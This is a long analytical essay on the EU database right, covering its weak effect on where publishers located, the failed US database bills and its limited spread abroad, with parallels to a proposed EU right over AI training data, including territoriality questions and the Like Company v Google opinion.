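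Neither route requires Europeans to do the compiling. The Dublin company could pay a sister company in Chicago to telephone restaurants and type in their opening hours. A court might ask whether the Dublin company bore the risk, but if it did, the database would qualify for the EU right even if all the jobs stayed in Chicago. So Article 11 could have worked as a legal incentive and still moved very little production.

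The incentive was also small for most firms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American publisher sells €2 million of data a year in Europe. Passwords and contracts stop most copying, and the rest costs it 5% of those sales, or €100,000. A European subsidiary with its own director, accounts and enough activity to count as a genuine link costs €150,000 a year. Even if the right stopped all the remaining copying, the publisher would lose €50,000 a year by setting one up.

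A publisher ten times as large would lose €1 million a year to copying in Europe, so a subsidiary there would easily pay for itself. But a company with €20 million of European sales very likely has an office in Europe already, so it can get the right without changing where it works.

The database right rewarded a firm in proportion to what it sold in Europe, however much of its business it moved there, and for many American firms the European share of sales was close to zero. Maurer and his co-authors pointed out in 2001 that almost all commercial data, such as telephone numbers, credit histories and television ratings, are local. A company that publishes the statutes of Iowa sells them mainly to lawyers in Iowa, and a copier would want the same customers. The right applies only to acts in the EU, so a Dublin subsidiary would not help the company against a copier in Des Moines.

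Commercial science was the most likely exception, because a genome database has customers on both continents. Maurer and his co-authors reported that commercial bioinformatics firms, which sell biological data and had the most to lose from copying, had so far decided that the extra protection was not worth disrupting their businesses. These firms already relied on contracts, download limits and frequent updates. The evidence is fairly thin, since it rests on Maurer's own research and information from the general counsel of one company, Incyte Genomics, when the right was only three years old. But these firms had the best reason to move, so the finding counts for more than a similar one about telephone directory publishers would.

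The EU used a similar condition again in 2019, when it gave press publishers a right over online uses of their articles. The right goes to publishers established in a member state (Rijo 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). A newspaper has even less reason than a database publisher to move to get the right, since most of its readers and reporters are in its home country.

### Why a training-data right could push the other way

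The database right rewarded producers for being in Europe, but an exclusive right over training would impose a cost on developers who copy works there. Developers can often choose where to copy. A publisher compiling a directory of Lyon's restaurants has reason to work in or near Lyon, but a developer with an office in Paris can train a model on rented computers in Texas. If the American rules on training are more lenient, the developer saves money by doing so.

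How much this matters depends on what triggers the duty to pay. Suppose a French developer makes €20 million profit on €100 million of European revenue a year. Licences for training in the EU would cost it €3 million a year, and moving its training to Texas would cost an extra €1 million. The alternative to licences is a levy of 1.25% on European revenue, the middle of the range Mistral proposed. The table shows the yearly cost of each choice. All the figures except the levy rate are invented.

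| What the developer does | Cost if it pays for training in the EU | Cost if it pays for selling in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Trains in Lyon and sells in Europe | €3 million | €1.25 million |
| Trains in Texas and sells in Europe | €1 million | €2.25 million |
| Stops selling in Europe | €20 million or more | €20 million or more |

If the duty applies to training, the developer moves its training from Lyon to Texas. Authors then receive nothing and Europe loses the data centre's business, though the right should help both. If the duty applies to sales, as under Open Future's levy, the developer has no reason to move.

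A duty on sales gives a company reason to leave the European market only once it exceeds the profit the company would otherwise make there. In this example the levy would have to reach 20% of revenue. A ban on models whose developers did not respect European copyright could reach that point sooner, because a developer might have to license or remove millions of works and train the model again. Companies sometimes hold products back from Europe. In July 2024 the American company Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal AI models in the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment.

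How strongly an exclusive right would push developers abroad also depends on how strict the other country's rules are. The EU's text and data mining exception is fairly generous to developers, while American courts have divided over fair use, and Anthropic's settlement shows how expensive the legal risk can be. A developer today might reasonably consider Lyon a safer place to train than Texas, at least on material whose owners haven't opted out. An exclusive right would remove that advantage.

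### Which law governs training abroad

The move to Texas is effective because copyright law is territorial. Under Rome II, the EU regulation that determines which country's law applies to civil wrongs, a court hearing an infringement claim applies the law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection. The photographer in Porto can seek protection for Portugal, but Portuguese copyright law covers only what happened there. If a developer copied her pictures in Texas, her claim over that copying falls under American law. A European court can sometimes apply American law, as the Munich court did in GEMA's case against Suno.

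*Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, a post on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, applies this to the finished model. If a developer makes all the copies for training outside the EU, the law of the country where the copying happens applies. Selling the model in Europe afterwards does not infringe the member states' text and data mining rules, because no more mining happens then.

Ordinary copyright law may provide one way around this. If a model contains copies of the works it was trained on, as the Munich court found for some song lyrics in GEMA's case against OpenAI, supplying the model in Europe could itself infringe copyright. But this would help only the owners of works that the model has memorised, which are unlikely to include the photographer's 2,000 pictures.

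### Attempts to reach it

The AI Act's article on copyright policies does not say whether a developer's policy has to cover training abroad. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) reports that Recital 106 implies it does, because lawmakers wanted to stop developers from seeking out countries with lenient rules. João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, told MLex that the recital brings more confusion than clarity.

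The confusion comes from two readings of the same duty. On the "minimalist" reading, a developer must comply with EU copyright law, which does not apply to copying in Texas, so its policy has to cover only the copying it does in the EU. On the "maximalist" reading, a developer that sells in the EU must respect European opt-outs everywhere, including in Texas. The minimalist reading fits better with the ordinary rule that a recital helps to interpret a law but cannot add an obligation to it, while the maximalist reading fits better with what the lawmakers evidently wanted. The maximalist reading would also remove most of the reason to move training abroad, since the same opt-outs would apply in Lyon and in Texas.

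Even then, authors would have different remedies in the two places. If a developer ignores an author's opt-out in Lyon, the author can sue for copyright infringement and claim damages. If it does so in Texas, the Commission's AI Office can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer may well fear the fine more than the lawsuits, but the author gets none of the money.

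The European Parliament's plan to apply EU copyright law to any generative model sold in the EU would go further. But the report by Parliament's legal affairs committee is inconsistent about how to do this. In one passage, the committee treats the change as a matter of interpretation, which suggests that judges could make it under present law. In another, it says that the principle of territoriality "must be adapted", to the extent that EU and international law permit, which suggests that the law would have to change first. A third passage deals with a developer's liability for copying in a member state's territory, which is the traditional rule.

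Lawyers at Covington, writing on the blog Inside Global Tech before Parliament's vote in March, called the proposal an "unorthodox" interpretation of territoriality. They expected developers who trained a model elsewhere and then sold it in the EU to face copyright liability there. Covington advises large technology companies, so its clients would bear that liability. "Unorthodox" still seems accurate, given how far the proposal departs from the ordinary rule.

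A ban on sale is easier to justify than a claim that European copyright governs copying in Texas. The EU often regulates what people may sell in its market, sometimes because of what happened abroad. A 2024 regulation, for instance, bans goods made with forced labour, wherever the factory is. A similar rule for models would only decide which models Europeans could buy, and American copyright law would still govern the copying. But it would not give an individual author a claim unless lawmakers added one. *Copyright law in European Union law and artificial intelligence*, a 2026 article on private international law, describes the general difficulty as a conflict between the EU's ambition to set global standards for AI and the territorial limits of copyright.

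A developer can avoid any duty on sales by not selling in Europe, and an opinion by another Advocate General, Athanasios Rantos, suggests that blocking European users online would probably be enough. His case, *Anne Frank Fonds*, concerns a website that blocks visitors from countries where a work is still in copyright, although some get around the block with a VPN, a service that disguises their location. *Geo-Blocking Isn't Perfect*, from the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law (IViR), summarises his January 2026 opinion. He rejected the idea that EU copyright law applies only if an online publisher targets a country's public, but he did not think a geo-blocked publication was unlawful because visitors could use a VPN. By analogy, an American developer that seriously tried to keep Europeans out would not be supplying its model in Europe just because a few of them got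 in.

### Like Company v Google

The first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice could have settled part of this. Like Company's claim against Google's Irish subsidiary concerns both training and chatbot answers. At the hearing, Advocate General Szpunar asked Google about territoriality and where the training took place, as the law scholar Andrés Guadamuz recounts in TechnoLlama's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright*.

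In his opinion of 3 November 2026 in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) considers whether EU copyright and related rights can protect against training outside the EU. He labels that part of the opinion hypothetical, however, and warns that his views on hypothetical matters are sometimes provisional and that he may refine them in later cases.

Szpunar called the training questions hypothetical partly because Like Company was relying on the wrong kind of right. According to Rijo, the company confirmed at the hearing that it does not claim copyright in the articles, only the press publishers' right. That right covers online uses, and Szpunar does not regard training as an online use. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he added for completeness that the text and data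 mining exception generally allows training on protected works. If that is right, training in Lyon is mostly lawful, and developers have less reason to move it abroad than many of them say.

The judges began deliberating on the day of the opinion, and the case was still pending on 16 November, when Schrepel (2026) discussed it in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*. Judgments usually follow an Advocate General's opinion by some months, so one seems likely in the first half of 2027. If the Court follows Szpunar's advice, it will not decide whether European law applies to training abroad.

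The question may come up again in other cases. Hungarian courts have referred two more disputes about generative AI and copyright, *Manchester United Fanatics Klub* and *Mobilguru*, according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog. The Court would have a much better case to decide it on than Like Company's if a claimant owned the copyright in its works and could show that a developer trained on them abroad.

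### Where developers train

In its lawsuit against Stability AI, Getty Images could not show that the London company had trained its model in Britain. At the time, British law allowed text and data mining without permission only for non-commercial research, so Stability had a legal reason to train elsewhere. But it may simply have rented computers wherever they were available. The case shows that a developer's office and its training can be in different countries, but not that copyright law was the reason.

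If Mistral trained in Texas and kept its engineers in Paris, Europe would lose the data centre's business but not the company. The bigger worry is that European developers would not survive, because they would face costs at home that larger foreign rivals could avoid. In the *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, a group of copyright scholars warned that a rash decision in *Like Company* could leave Europe with AI supplied as a service by non-European multinationals, without solving the problems of consent and payment. The warning is plausible, but it is a prediction about the effect of a court ruling, not of a levy.

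Companies that warn about the cost of European rules usually have something to gain, such as the liability shield that Mistral wants. Their warnings would be more convincing if they could show that Mistral or another European developer had moved a training run because of copyright, and how much that saved.

### What would settle the question

The record on the database right lacks evidence about companies. An investigator could take the American publishers listed in the Gale Directory in 1996 and search European company registers for subsidiaries they founded over the next five years. If the right attracted them, publishers with large European sales and easily copied data should have opened more subsidiaries than publishers of local data, and the number of new subsidiaries should have jumped around 1998. Interviews could then establish whether those subsidiaries employed anyone.

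Britain's departure from the EU allows a second test, with better records, of whether the right affects where publishers locate. Since January 2021, a British company without an EU establishment has not qualified for the right in the EU for any new database. This gave British publishers with many continental customers a reason to set up a company in Dublin or Amsterdam that publishers with only British customers did not have. Publishers had other reasons to open EU offices at that time, such as data protection rules, so the comparison should also include firms that sell to the continent but do not make databases.

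For AI, investigators need to know where training happens. The AI Office could require every developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU to report the country of each large training run, starting before any new right takes effect. Investigators could also study Japan and Singapore, whose broad exceptions for data analysis took effect in 2019 and 2021, to see whether developers trained more there afterwards than in similar countries that did not change their laws.

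The clearest test would compare two kinds of AI training within Europe. A developer that trains on text and pictures from the open web would owe money under a new right, while a manufacturer that trains a model on readings from its own turbines would not. Both need chips and cheap electricity. If training on web data moved out of Europe after the right took effect and training on turbine data stayed, the right would be the likely cause. If both moved, the price of electricity would be a better explanation.

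## Did other countries adopt the right?

More than thirty countries now have the database right, and nearly all of them adopted it to join the EU or keep close ties with it. Under its reciprocity rule, the EU offered the right to all American publishers if Congress passed a similar law, but Congress never did. An individual American publisher could get the right by opening a European company.

### How reciprocity was meant to export the right

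A country has little reason to copy another's new right if national treatment already gives its citizens that right abroad. If Europe had protected American databases on those terms, American publishers could have sued copiers in Europe while American users went on copying European databases for free. Europe instead required reciprocity, protecting American databases only if the United States protected European ones.

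In the restaurant directory example, the reciprocity rule was meant to work as follows. A Chicago publisher would discover that a rival in Lyon could lawfully copy its listings, and would complain to Congress. Congress would pass a law protecting databases in the United States, including those of the Lyon firm. The EU's Council would then extend the European right to American makers.

This can go wrong at every step. The Chicago publisher may sell too little in Europe to complain, or it may open a subsidiary in Dublin instead. American firms that reuse other people's data may lobby harder against the law than publishers lobby for it, because it would restrict them at home. Congress also can't be sure that passing the law would win American databases protection in Europe, since the directive refers only to "comparable" protection and leaves the decision to the Council.

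### The American bills, 1996 to 2004

In the years just after *Feist*, American database publishers did not actively lobby Congress to replace the protection they had lost, according to Band (1999), *Armageddon on the Potomac*. Band was a Washington lawyer, and as his title suggests, the article openly favours opponents of the database bills that followed. The first bill, H.R. 3531, came in the spring of 1996, soon after the EU adopted its directive. It would have protected databases for 25 years, ten more than the directive, but it died at the end of that Congress. So the European law did at least put the subject on Congress's agenda.

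US Representative Howard Coble, who chaired the House subcommittee on intellectual property, introduced H.R. 2652 in October 1997. It would have banned extracting a substantial part of a collection of information, or using it in commerce, in a way that harmed the maker's actual or potential market. Its main supporters were Reed Elsevier, Thomson, the American Medical Association and the stock exchanges. Band points out that they all controlled the sources of their information or had special access to them, so a stronger right would not have raised their costs.

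Reed Elsevier was already a European company, so it did not need reciprocity to get the right in Europe. It stood to gain protection in the United States. This suggests that European discrimination was partly a convenient argument for US protection that the largest publishers wanted anyway.

The opponents included Bloomberg, Dun & Bradstreet, AT&T, MCI, scientists and librarians. Bloomberg and Dun & Bradstreet sold databases but built them partly from other people's data. The opponents argued that copyright, contracts and technical barriers were enough, and that an American publisher could get the European right through a subsidiary. By Band's account, the House responded to complaints by granting a specific exemption to each industry that explained its problem, which left the bill's basic structure unchanged and did nothing for industries too disorganised to lobby.

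The House passed H.R. 2652 on 19 May 1998, by voice vote in a nearly empty chamber. The leadership had moved the vote several hours earlier, and only one opponent was present. Coble then attached the bill to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a much larger copyright law, and the House passed it again on 4 August, which forced the Senate to deal with it.

Senator Orrin Hatch, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, made the two sides negotiate. Meanwhile, the Justice Department's lawyers concluded that the bill was probably unconstitutional because it conflicted with the copyright clause and the First Amendment. Hatch's staff redrafted it until it resembled a rule against unfair competition. Reichman, in *Database Protection at the Crossroads* (1999), thought this draft failed mainly because time ran out, whereas Band says the publishers rejected it at a critical moment. Hatch dropped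 the database part that autumn. In exchange, Coble kept a section protecting boat hull designs, and that section became law.

Coble tried again in January 1999 with H.R. 354. House Committee on the Judiciary (1999) warned that the directive could put American firms at "an enormous competitive disadvantage" in Europe. It rejected the view that an exclusive right was necessary and offered what it called comparable protection through a rule against misappropriation, the unfair taking of someone else's work. The bill was harsher than the directive in some respects, since a first offence committed for commercial gain could bring five years in prison, but it also required a claimant to show material harm to its market and prove that the copied portion had first gone on sale no more than fifteen years earlier.

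Four months later the leaders of the House Commerce Committee introduced a rival bill, H.R. 1858. It would have banned only the distribution of a duplicate database in competition with the original, and only the Federal Trade Commission could have enforced it. According to Band and Kono's *The Database Protection Debate in the 106th Congress*, a dispute over share-price data made a compromise harder. The stock exchanges supported Coble's bill, while Bloomberg and the broker Charles Schwab feared that the exchanges would use it to charge more for live quotes.

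Both committees approved their own bills in 1999. The House leadership asked them to agree on one, their staffs failed to do so, and both bills died at the end of 2000. Information Today called the dispute a "turf war". A European-style law probably came closest to passing in the autumn of 1998, when the House had already voted for it twice. Some opponents thought it came close in 1999 and again in 2000, but the later bills never reached the House floor, and no one formally introduced a counterpart in the Senate.

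In March 2001 the chairmen of the two committees announced that they were committed to passing a database bill that year. Nobody introduced one in that Congress (Jeweler 2004, *Protecting Noncreative Databases*).

The last serious attempt was H.R. 3261, which Coble introduced in October 2003. His subcommittee approved it by 10 votes to 4, according to *House Panel Approves Database Protection Bill*, and the full Judiciary Committee approved it in January 2004. The bill covered copying only if it happened in a "time sensitive manner", served the same market as the original and threatened the database's existence or quality. The sponsors evidently knew that the bill's constitutional basis was weak, because it would have repealed itself if the Supreme Court struck down its central section within ten years.

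The Commerce Committee recommended in March 2004 that the House reject the bill. Its report, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Database and Collections of Information Misappropriation Act* (2004), cited growth of 147% in the database market since *Feist* and found no compelling evidence that the industry was in danger. It also objected that the bill would protect information for as long as it kept its commercial value, although courts applying the older misappropriation doctrine had protected news for hours and basketball scores for minutes. The growth figure does not show how the industry would have fared with protection, but the sponsors had the burden of proof and no better figures. The committee did not mention Europe in explaining its position.

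| Bill | What it would have forbidden | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 3531 (1996) | Taking or reusing a substantial part, for 25 years | Died without a vote |
| H.R. 2652 (1997–98) | Taking or using a substantial part so as to harm an actual or potential market | Passed the House twice |
| H.R. 354 (1999–2000) | Taking or supplying a substantial part so as to cause material harm to the maker's market | Judiciary Committee approved it |
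| H.R. 1858 (1999–2000) | Distributing a duplicate in competition with the original | Commerce Committee approved it |
| H.R. 3261 (2003–04) | Supplying a substantial part while it is time-sensitive, in a way that threatens the database | Judiciary Committee approved it, Commerce Committee opposed it |
| H.R. 3872 (2004) | Free-riding by a direct competitor on highly time-sensitive data | Commerce Committee approved it |

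The bills became narrower over time. H.R. 3531 would almost certainly have counted as comparable to the European right, but H.R. 3872 almost certainly would not. So even if a bill had passed in 2004, American publishers might well not have gained the database right in Europe.

Opposition from large companies that depended on other people's data explains the failure to pass a database law better than the committees' rivalry does. The rivalry accounts for the stalemate in 1999 and 2000, but not for the Senate's decision to drop the database title in 1998. The companies opposed the legislation throughout, and the constitutional doubts gave them a respectable argument. The Clinton administration was not very interested in reciprocity either. It thought that existing law left a gap and wanted some legislation, but said that the United States should decide for itself how much protection was right,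 without worrying about whether it was comparable to the EU's. Band and Kono add that the administration saw reciprocal protection as a subject for negotiation between the two governments, in which the merits of the American law would matter little.

### The treaty that the conference did not discuss

A treaty would have spread the right much faster than pressure on one legislature at a time. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents, copyright and similar rights, had drafted one, the *Basic Proposal for the Substantive Provisions of the Treaty on Intellectual Property*, dated 30 August 1996. Both the EU and the United States had put forward proposals. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Database Protection And Access Issues, Recommendations* explains that the United States wrote its own because it had substantial concerns about the European one.

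The diplomatic conference met in Geneva that December and adopted two copyright treaties. It never discussed the database text (WIPO 1997) and adopted only a recommendation on the subject. The copyright treaties had taken up the time, and delegates from other regions thought a database treaty was premature. Reichman also credits papers from the International Council for Science, a federation of scientific bodies, with a prominent part in blocking an early treaty.

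At another WIPO meeting in September 1997, the EU offered its directive as a model. South Africa, speaking for the African countries, wanted national and regional discussions first, and many delegations said that existing law was sufficient (*WIPO Information Meeting on Database Protection*). In 2002 WIPO commissioned six studies of what the right would do to developing and transition countries. In June 2003 its copyright committee decided to discuss database protection twice more, in 2004 and 2005, and after that only if a delegation asked (WIPO's *Protection of Non-Original Databases*).

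At the time, Band and Kono thought that WIPO would probably take up the treaty again once the United States had a law, because the Americans and Europeans would then press for it together. CODATA's *History of Database Protection*, from an international committee on scientific data, predicted that a treaty could bring the new protection to 171 countries. If these predictions were correct, opponents of the American bills kept the right out of much of the world as well as their own country. Nobody can test this, but the EU had no comparable partner after the bills failed.

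### Who has the right, and why

WIPO's *Summary on Existing Legislation Concerning Intellectual Property in Non-Original Databases* (2002) lists 28 countries whose laws explicitly protected unoriginal databases. Fifteen were EU members. Three more, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, belonged to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends most EU market law to a few neighbours. Nine were negotiating to join the EU, and all nine joined in 2004. Mexico was the only country on the list without such a tie. The survey missed a few countries whose laws were not available in WIPO's working languages, but the link to the EU is clear.

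| Why the country has the right | Countries |
|---|---|
| EU membership | The 27 member states |
| The EEA agreement | Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway |
| Aligning its law with the EU's as a candidate | Turkey, and earlier the states that joined from 2004 |
| Kept the right after leaving the EU | Britain |
| No obligation to copy the directive itself | Mexico, South Korea, Russia |

Some other countries that have trade agreements with the EU adopted the right too, according to WIPO. The EU offered membership or market access in exchange for adopting hundreds of laws, including the database right. Adoption on these terms reflects the EU's bargaining power and is very weak evidence that the right itself was attractive.

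Gönül (2026), in *The Legal Protection of Databases*, attributes Turkey's database right to its EU candidacy and calls the harmonisation superficial. Turkey copied the right but not the text and data mining exceptions that the EU added in 2019, so a Turkish developer may now face a stricter database law than a French one. When the EU corrects its directive, a country that copied the old version has to legislate again to get the correction.

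Without an amendment, British law would have gone on protecting database makers from the EEA after Britain left the EU, while excluding British ones, so the government replaced "EEA" with "UK" in its regulations. Critics had complained that the EU created the right without good evidence. The government considered abolishing it for new databases but thought there was too little evidence to justify that, according to an opinion on *The Intellectual Property (Copyright and Related Rights) (Amendment) (EU Exit) Regulations 2018* (2018) by the Regulatory Policy Committee, an official watchdog.

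Britain and the EU now have almost the same right, but neither automatically protects new databases made by the other's nationals. Even if a country offers comparable protection, its nationals' databases do not get the EU right until the Council concludes an agreement. The prospect of an agreement was meant to persuade the United States to offer similar protection, but the Council appears to have concluded only one, in 2003, for the Isle of Man, a British dependency with about 80,000 people.

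Mexico was the first of the countries that were freer to choose, with a copyright law that came into force in March 1997 and protects unoriginal databases for five years. WIPO found no explicit investment test in the law and no specific rule on foreign makers. Mexico would probably have copied more of the directive if it had been seeking protection in Europe.

South Korea's copyright law has given database makers a right since July 2003. The right also lasts five years, and a substantial new investment can renew it. The law protects foreign makers under treaties and can limit protection for those whose countries do not protect Koreans. Korea borrowed the reciprocity condition as well as the right, but it is not clear that it received anything from Europe in return.

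Russia's right took effect in 2008, in Part IV of its Civil Code, and lasts fifteen years. The law presumes that a database with at least 10,000 separate items needed a substantial investment, which is useful because the directive gives no figure for this. Foreign makers qualify if their own country protects Russian makers. Russia had promised in its 1994 partnership agreement with the EU to raise its protection of intellectual property to a level similar to the EU's, so its choice to adopt the right was only partly free.

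### Unfair competition instead of property

Japan and China, the two largest economies in Asia, did not create a database right. In the late 1990s, Reichman saw signs that Japan would choose an unfair competition approach, and in 2001 a Tokyo court held that copying a rival's uncopyrightable database of car data could be a civil wrong. In 2018 Japan amended its Unfair Competition Prevention Act to cover valuable data that a business supplies to selected customers under electronic controls, such as a password. The rule took effect in July 2019 and applies to people who obtain or use the data wrongfully. It would not protect a restaurant directory that a firm publishes on the open web.

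Chinese courts first protected data under a general clause against unfair competition. In a 2016 case, the social network Weibo won against Maimai, a professional networking app that had taken its users' data. An amended law, in force since October 2025, forbids businesses from obtaining or using a competitor's lawfully held data through fraud, coercion or bypassing technical protection.

These rules are close to the alternative the American opponents offered. They restrict independent users only if their conduct is unfair. They also don't depend on reciprocity, because the Paris Convention, the main treaty on industrial property, requires national treatment in unfair competition law. A Chicago data company should therefore be able to sue in Tokyo on the same terms as a Japanese one.

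### The chip right did spread

Reciprocity has worked before. In 1984 the United States created a ten-year right in the layouts of semiconductor chips, the patterns that determine where each component goes. Copying a layout was then much cheaper than designing one, and neither patents nor copyright clearly prevented it. Congress made protection for foreign firms depend largely on what their own countries did to protect layouts.

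Japan passed a similar law in 1985. The European Community adopted a directive in December 1986 that required its members to have a law in place by November 1987. The other main chip-making regions had therefore responded within about three years, and many smaller countries followed. American officials could also give foreign firms temporary protection while their governments worked on a law, which rewarded governments for starting.

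A separate treaty on chip layouts, signed in Washington in 1989, never came into force, partly because the United States and Japan thought it too weak. But the 1994 TRIPS agreement, the World Trade Organization's rules on intellectual property, adopted most of its provisions and strengthened them. Most members, including many that make no chips, must now protect chip layouts, though the least developed countries have until July 2034 to comply. Between members that apply these rules, the right no longer depends on reciprocity.

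Hardly anyone has used the chip layout right. American courts have decided very few cases under it, the best known being *Brooktree v. Advanced Micro Devices* (1992) and *Altera v. Clear Logic* (2005). The usual explanation is that manufacturing became so specialised that copying a layout was no longer a quick way to make a working chip. The right's wide adoption is therefore not evidence of its value.

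The chip right spread and the database right did not, for several reasons. Japanese chip makers sold heavily in the United States and had a lot to lose there, whereas most American data had few customers in Europe. The chip right also had few opponents because it was narrow. It mainly affected chip makers, and it expressly allowed them to study a competitor's layout and use what they learned in an original design. A database right affects every bank, laboratory and publisher that reuses data. An American database publisher could also gain the European right by opening a subsidiary in Europe.

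The House Judiciary Committee cited the chip law in 1999 as a precedent for adding a copyright-related right to American law. It was a fair precedent for the drafting, but the politics were quite different.

### Rights over AI outside the EU

If a right over AI training counts as copyright, the copyright treaties generally require national treatment, meaning that a country must protect foreigners as it protects its own nationals. It then can't withhold the right from foreigners to press their governments to adopt it. Legislators who want reciprocity therefore have to present payment for training as something other than copyright, and it is uncertain whether that would survive a legal challenge.

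The AI bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 would let rightholders forbid the use of their works to train commercial AI systems and entitle them to payment if developers use the works. Foreigners living abroad would be paid only if their country gives Brazilians equivalent protection. This applies the database directive's reciprocity rule to AI, although Brazil never adopted the database right. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, which put off a vote until 2026.

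American film studios, publishers and record companies earn far more abroad than American database publishers did, so they would have a stronger reason to ask Congress for a matching law. But AI developers would oppose them, much as broadcasters have opposed American musicians over radio royalties. The United States does not make ordinary radio stations pay performers when they play a recording. Many other countries do, and some have refused to pay American performers in return. American musicians have complained for decades, but Congress has not changed the rule. The payments from one country would probably be too small to persuade Congress to pass a matching law for AI, though those from an EU-wide levy with a reciprocity condition might be large enough.

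In December 2025, India's industry ministry proposed a different plan in a working paper. AI developers could train on any work they can lawfully access, and rightholders could not refuse. Developers would pay royalties to a central body once they commercialise a system. The government invited comments until early 2026. The proposal would need an amendment to the Copyright Act to take effect.

India's plan resembles the levies that Mistral and Open Future have proposed for Europe. The resemblance doesn't show who copied whom, because India's paper came before those proposals and European scholars had discussed such payments even earlier.

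Ukraine's copyright law, in force since January 2023, created a sui generis right, separate from copyright, in AI output that is generated without human creativity. The right belongs to whoever owns or licenses the program and lasts 25 years. Ukraine is an EU candidate, but EU law did not require the right, and no other country is known to have enacted a similar one.

Britain's 1988 copyright act gives a work that a computer generates with no human author fifty years of copyright, which belongs to the person who made the arrangements for creating it. Ireland, New Zealand, India, South Africa and Hong Kong adopted similar wording. They did so without any threat, because their copyright laws have British roots and their drafters often looked to British law. If Britain drops the rule, as its government has proposed, those countries will keep theirs until their own legislatures repeal them, much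 as Turkey still has the 1996 version of the database right.

### What would count as spread

A country should count as having adopted the right only if it is outside the EU and the EEA, is not a candidate for membership, has no agreement with the EU that requires the law, and has the right in force. The last condition excludes the United States, where H.R. 2652 passed the House twice but never became law. A simple count of countries would mislead, because an EU law on AI training would apply in 27 countries at once and probably reach the EEA and the candidates soon afterwards. It would also make the database right look like a great success.

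By this test, the database right has spread to Mexico and South Korea, and arguably to Russia, in about three decades, whereas the chip right reached Japan in about a year. We lack evidence that reciprocity persuaded Mexico, South Korea or Russia to adopt the database right.

If the EU creates a right over AI training data, five years after the law takes effect would be a reasonable time to check whether other countries have adopted a similar one. Ministers' statements and committee reports in an adopting country would suggest EU influence if they mention the European law or payments that the country's own authors are losing in Europe. Without such evidence, a Brazilian or Indian law might have developed independently of the EU's.

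Changes in company behaviour should be counted separately from adoption by other countries. If an American developer pays a levy on its European revenue, the right has not spread. If the same developer starts to respect European opt-outs when it trains models for every market, European rules have changed practice in the United States without an act of Congress. The database right could not do this, because a publisher could follow one rule for customers in Europe and another for customers in the United States. An AI developer would have to train two models to do the same.

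## What the right cost, and how courts and lawmakers corrected it

If the database right led to few extra databases, its value depends mostly on how much it burdened everyone else. The first evidence of that burden came from lawsuits. By the autumn of 2001, companies that held telephone listings, sports fixtures, concert times or broadcast schedules had brought at least half of all cases under the directive, although they made up fewer than 5% of companies. On average, they had therefore brought at least 19 times as many cases per company as the rest.

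These companies had created their data themselves, so nobody else could collect it independently. In theory, the right does the most harm in such cases.

### The early lawsuits

Many early cases concerned products that other firms wanted to make from a database owner's data. *Abuse of Database Right* (Hugenholtz, 2005) describes telephone operators, broadcasters and sports organisers using the right to control the markets for subscriber data, television guides and off-track betting. Public trade registries also claimed it, to protect the income from their records. Courts set a low bar for protection, and one collection of 251 hyperlinks qualified. Database owners also sued online services that let people search several news, job or property sites at once, and in Germany they won most of these cases.

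Some of the disputes were mainly about who got the money. The British Horseracing Board, which governed British racing, expected to earn £100 million a year from licensing its data, according to Pinsent Masons' *Should Europe repeal its database law*. Bookmakers can hardly take bets without knowing which horses are running, so most of them would have paid, and the money would largely have moved from bookmakers and their customers to racing. An owner that refuses to license does more damage, because the public goes without a product.

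This happened in the Netherlands, where the public broadcaster NOS and the commercial broadcaster HMG refused to license their programme listings to the newspaper *De Telegraaf*. The Dutch competition authority, in its first decision, called the refusal an abuse of a dominant position and provisionally ordered a licence. The civil courts also found an abuse. But the administrative appeal court overturned the decision because the authority had not explained why a newspaper with listings would be a new product. The directive's drafters had dropped the compulsory licence and left such cases to competition law, which was a slow substitute. The dispute had lasted almost a decade when Hugenholtz described it.

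### What users reported

In its 2018 evaluation, the European Commission reported no significant case of the right blocking access to data. It thought the Court of Justice had removed the main danger in 2004, and contracts restricted access much more than the right did. Users considering a database worried most about its price and contract terms.

Users who answered the Commission's consultation were less satisfied. Among those with an opinion, 63.5% thought the directive's costs outweighed its benefits, and 19.2% thought the opposite. These percentages would fit 33 and 10 people out of 52. But in the contractor's survey, 48% of users reported no extra costs from the right, 13% reported moderate costs and nobody reported high ones. Both results could be correct if most users bear a small cost and get almost nothing in return. The survey is probably the better guide to the size of the costs,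 because people with a grievance are more likely to answer a public consultation.

Neither exercise would have counted projects that people abandoned because they could not tell whether the right applied. Communia (2017), an association that campaigns for the public domain, argued that this happens often. Nobody records abandoned projects, but there is some indirect evidence. Wikidata, the database of facts behind Wikipedia, and Europeana, a portal to the collections of European museums and libraries, both gave up all rights in their data so that others could reuse it without worrying. Their managers evidently thought the right would deter people from using the data.

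Some of the clearest misuse came from public authorities. A French local authority used the right to refuse to let a genealogy website reuse its records. A lower court agreed, but France's highest administrative court overturned that judgment in 2017. Practitioners told the Commission that authorities had also blocked others from reusing census, map and traffic data. Taxpayers had already paid for this data, so the right was not needed to encourage anyone to collect it.

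### The cost to science

Researchers complained the most. Three quarters of the academic and research respondents to the consultation thought the directive struck the wrong balance, although there were only about nine of them. The optional research exception covers extraction but not re-utilisation. A biologist can therefore download a protected database to study it, but cannot publish a corrected version. Only 18% of users in the consultation had ever relied on the exception.

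Biologists have a practical reason to want to republish whole databases. Several long-running, hand-curated reference collections no longer meet their users' needs. Software cannot query some of them, and others lack clear version records or permanent identifiers for their entries. Another group could copy such a collection and improve it, but would need the owner's permission if the database right applies.

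The right probably does not cover most of these collections. Public grants usually pay for producing the data, and spending on data production has not counted as a qualifying investment since 2004. The grant holders also may not bear the financial risk required of a database maker. But a laboratory may need a lawyer to establish this, and it may well give up instead. This harm is plausible, but I would not call it proven, because the argument rests on what the law might prevent, not on an actual case in which somebody had to abandon a replacement.

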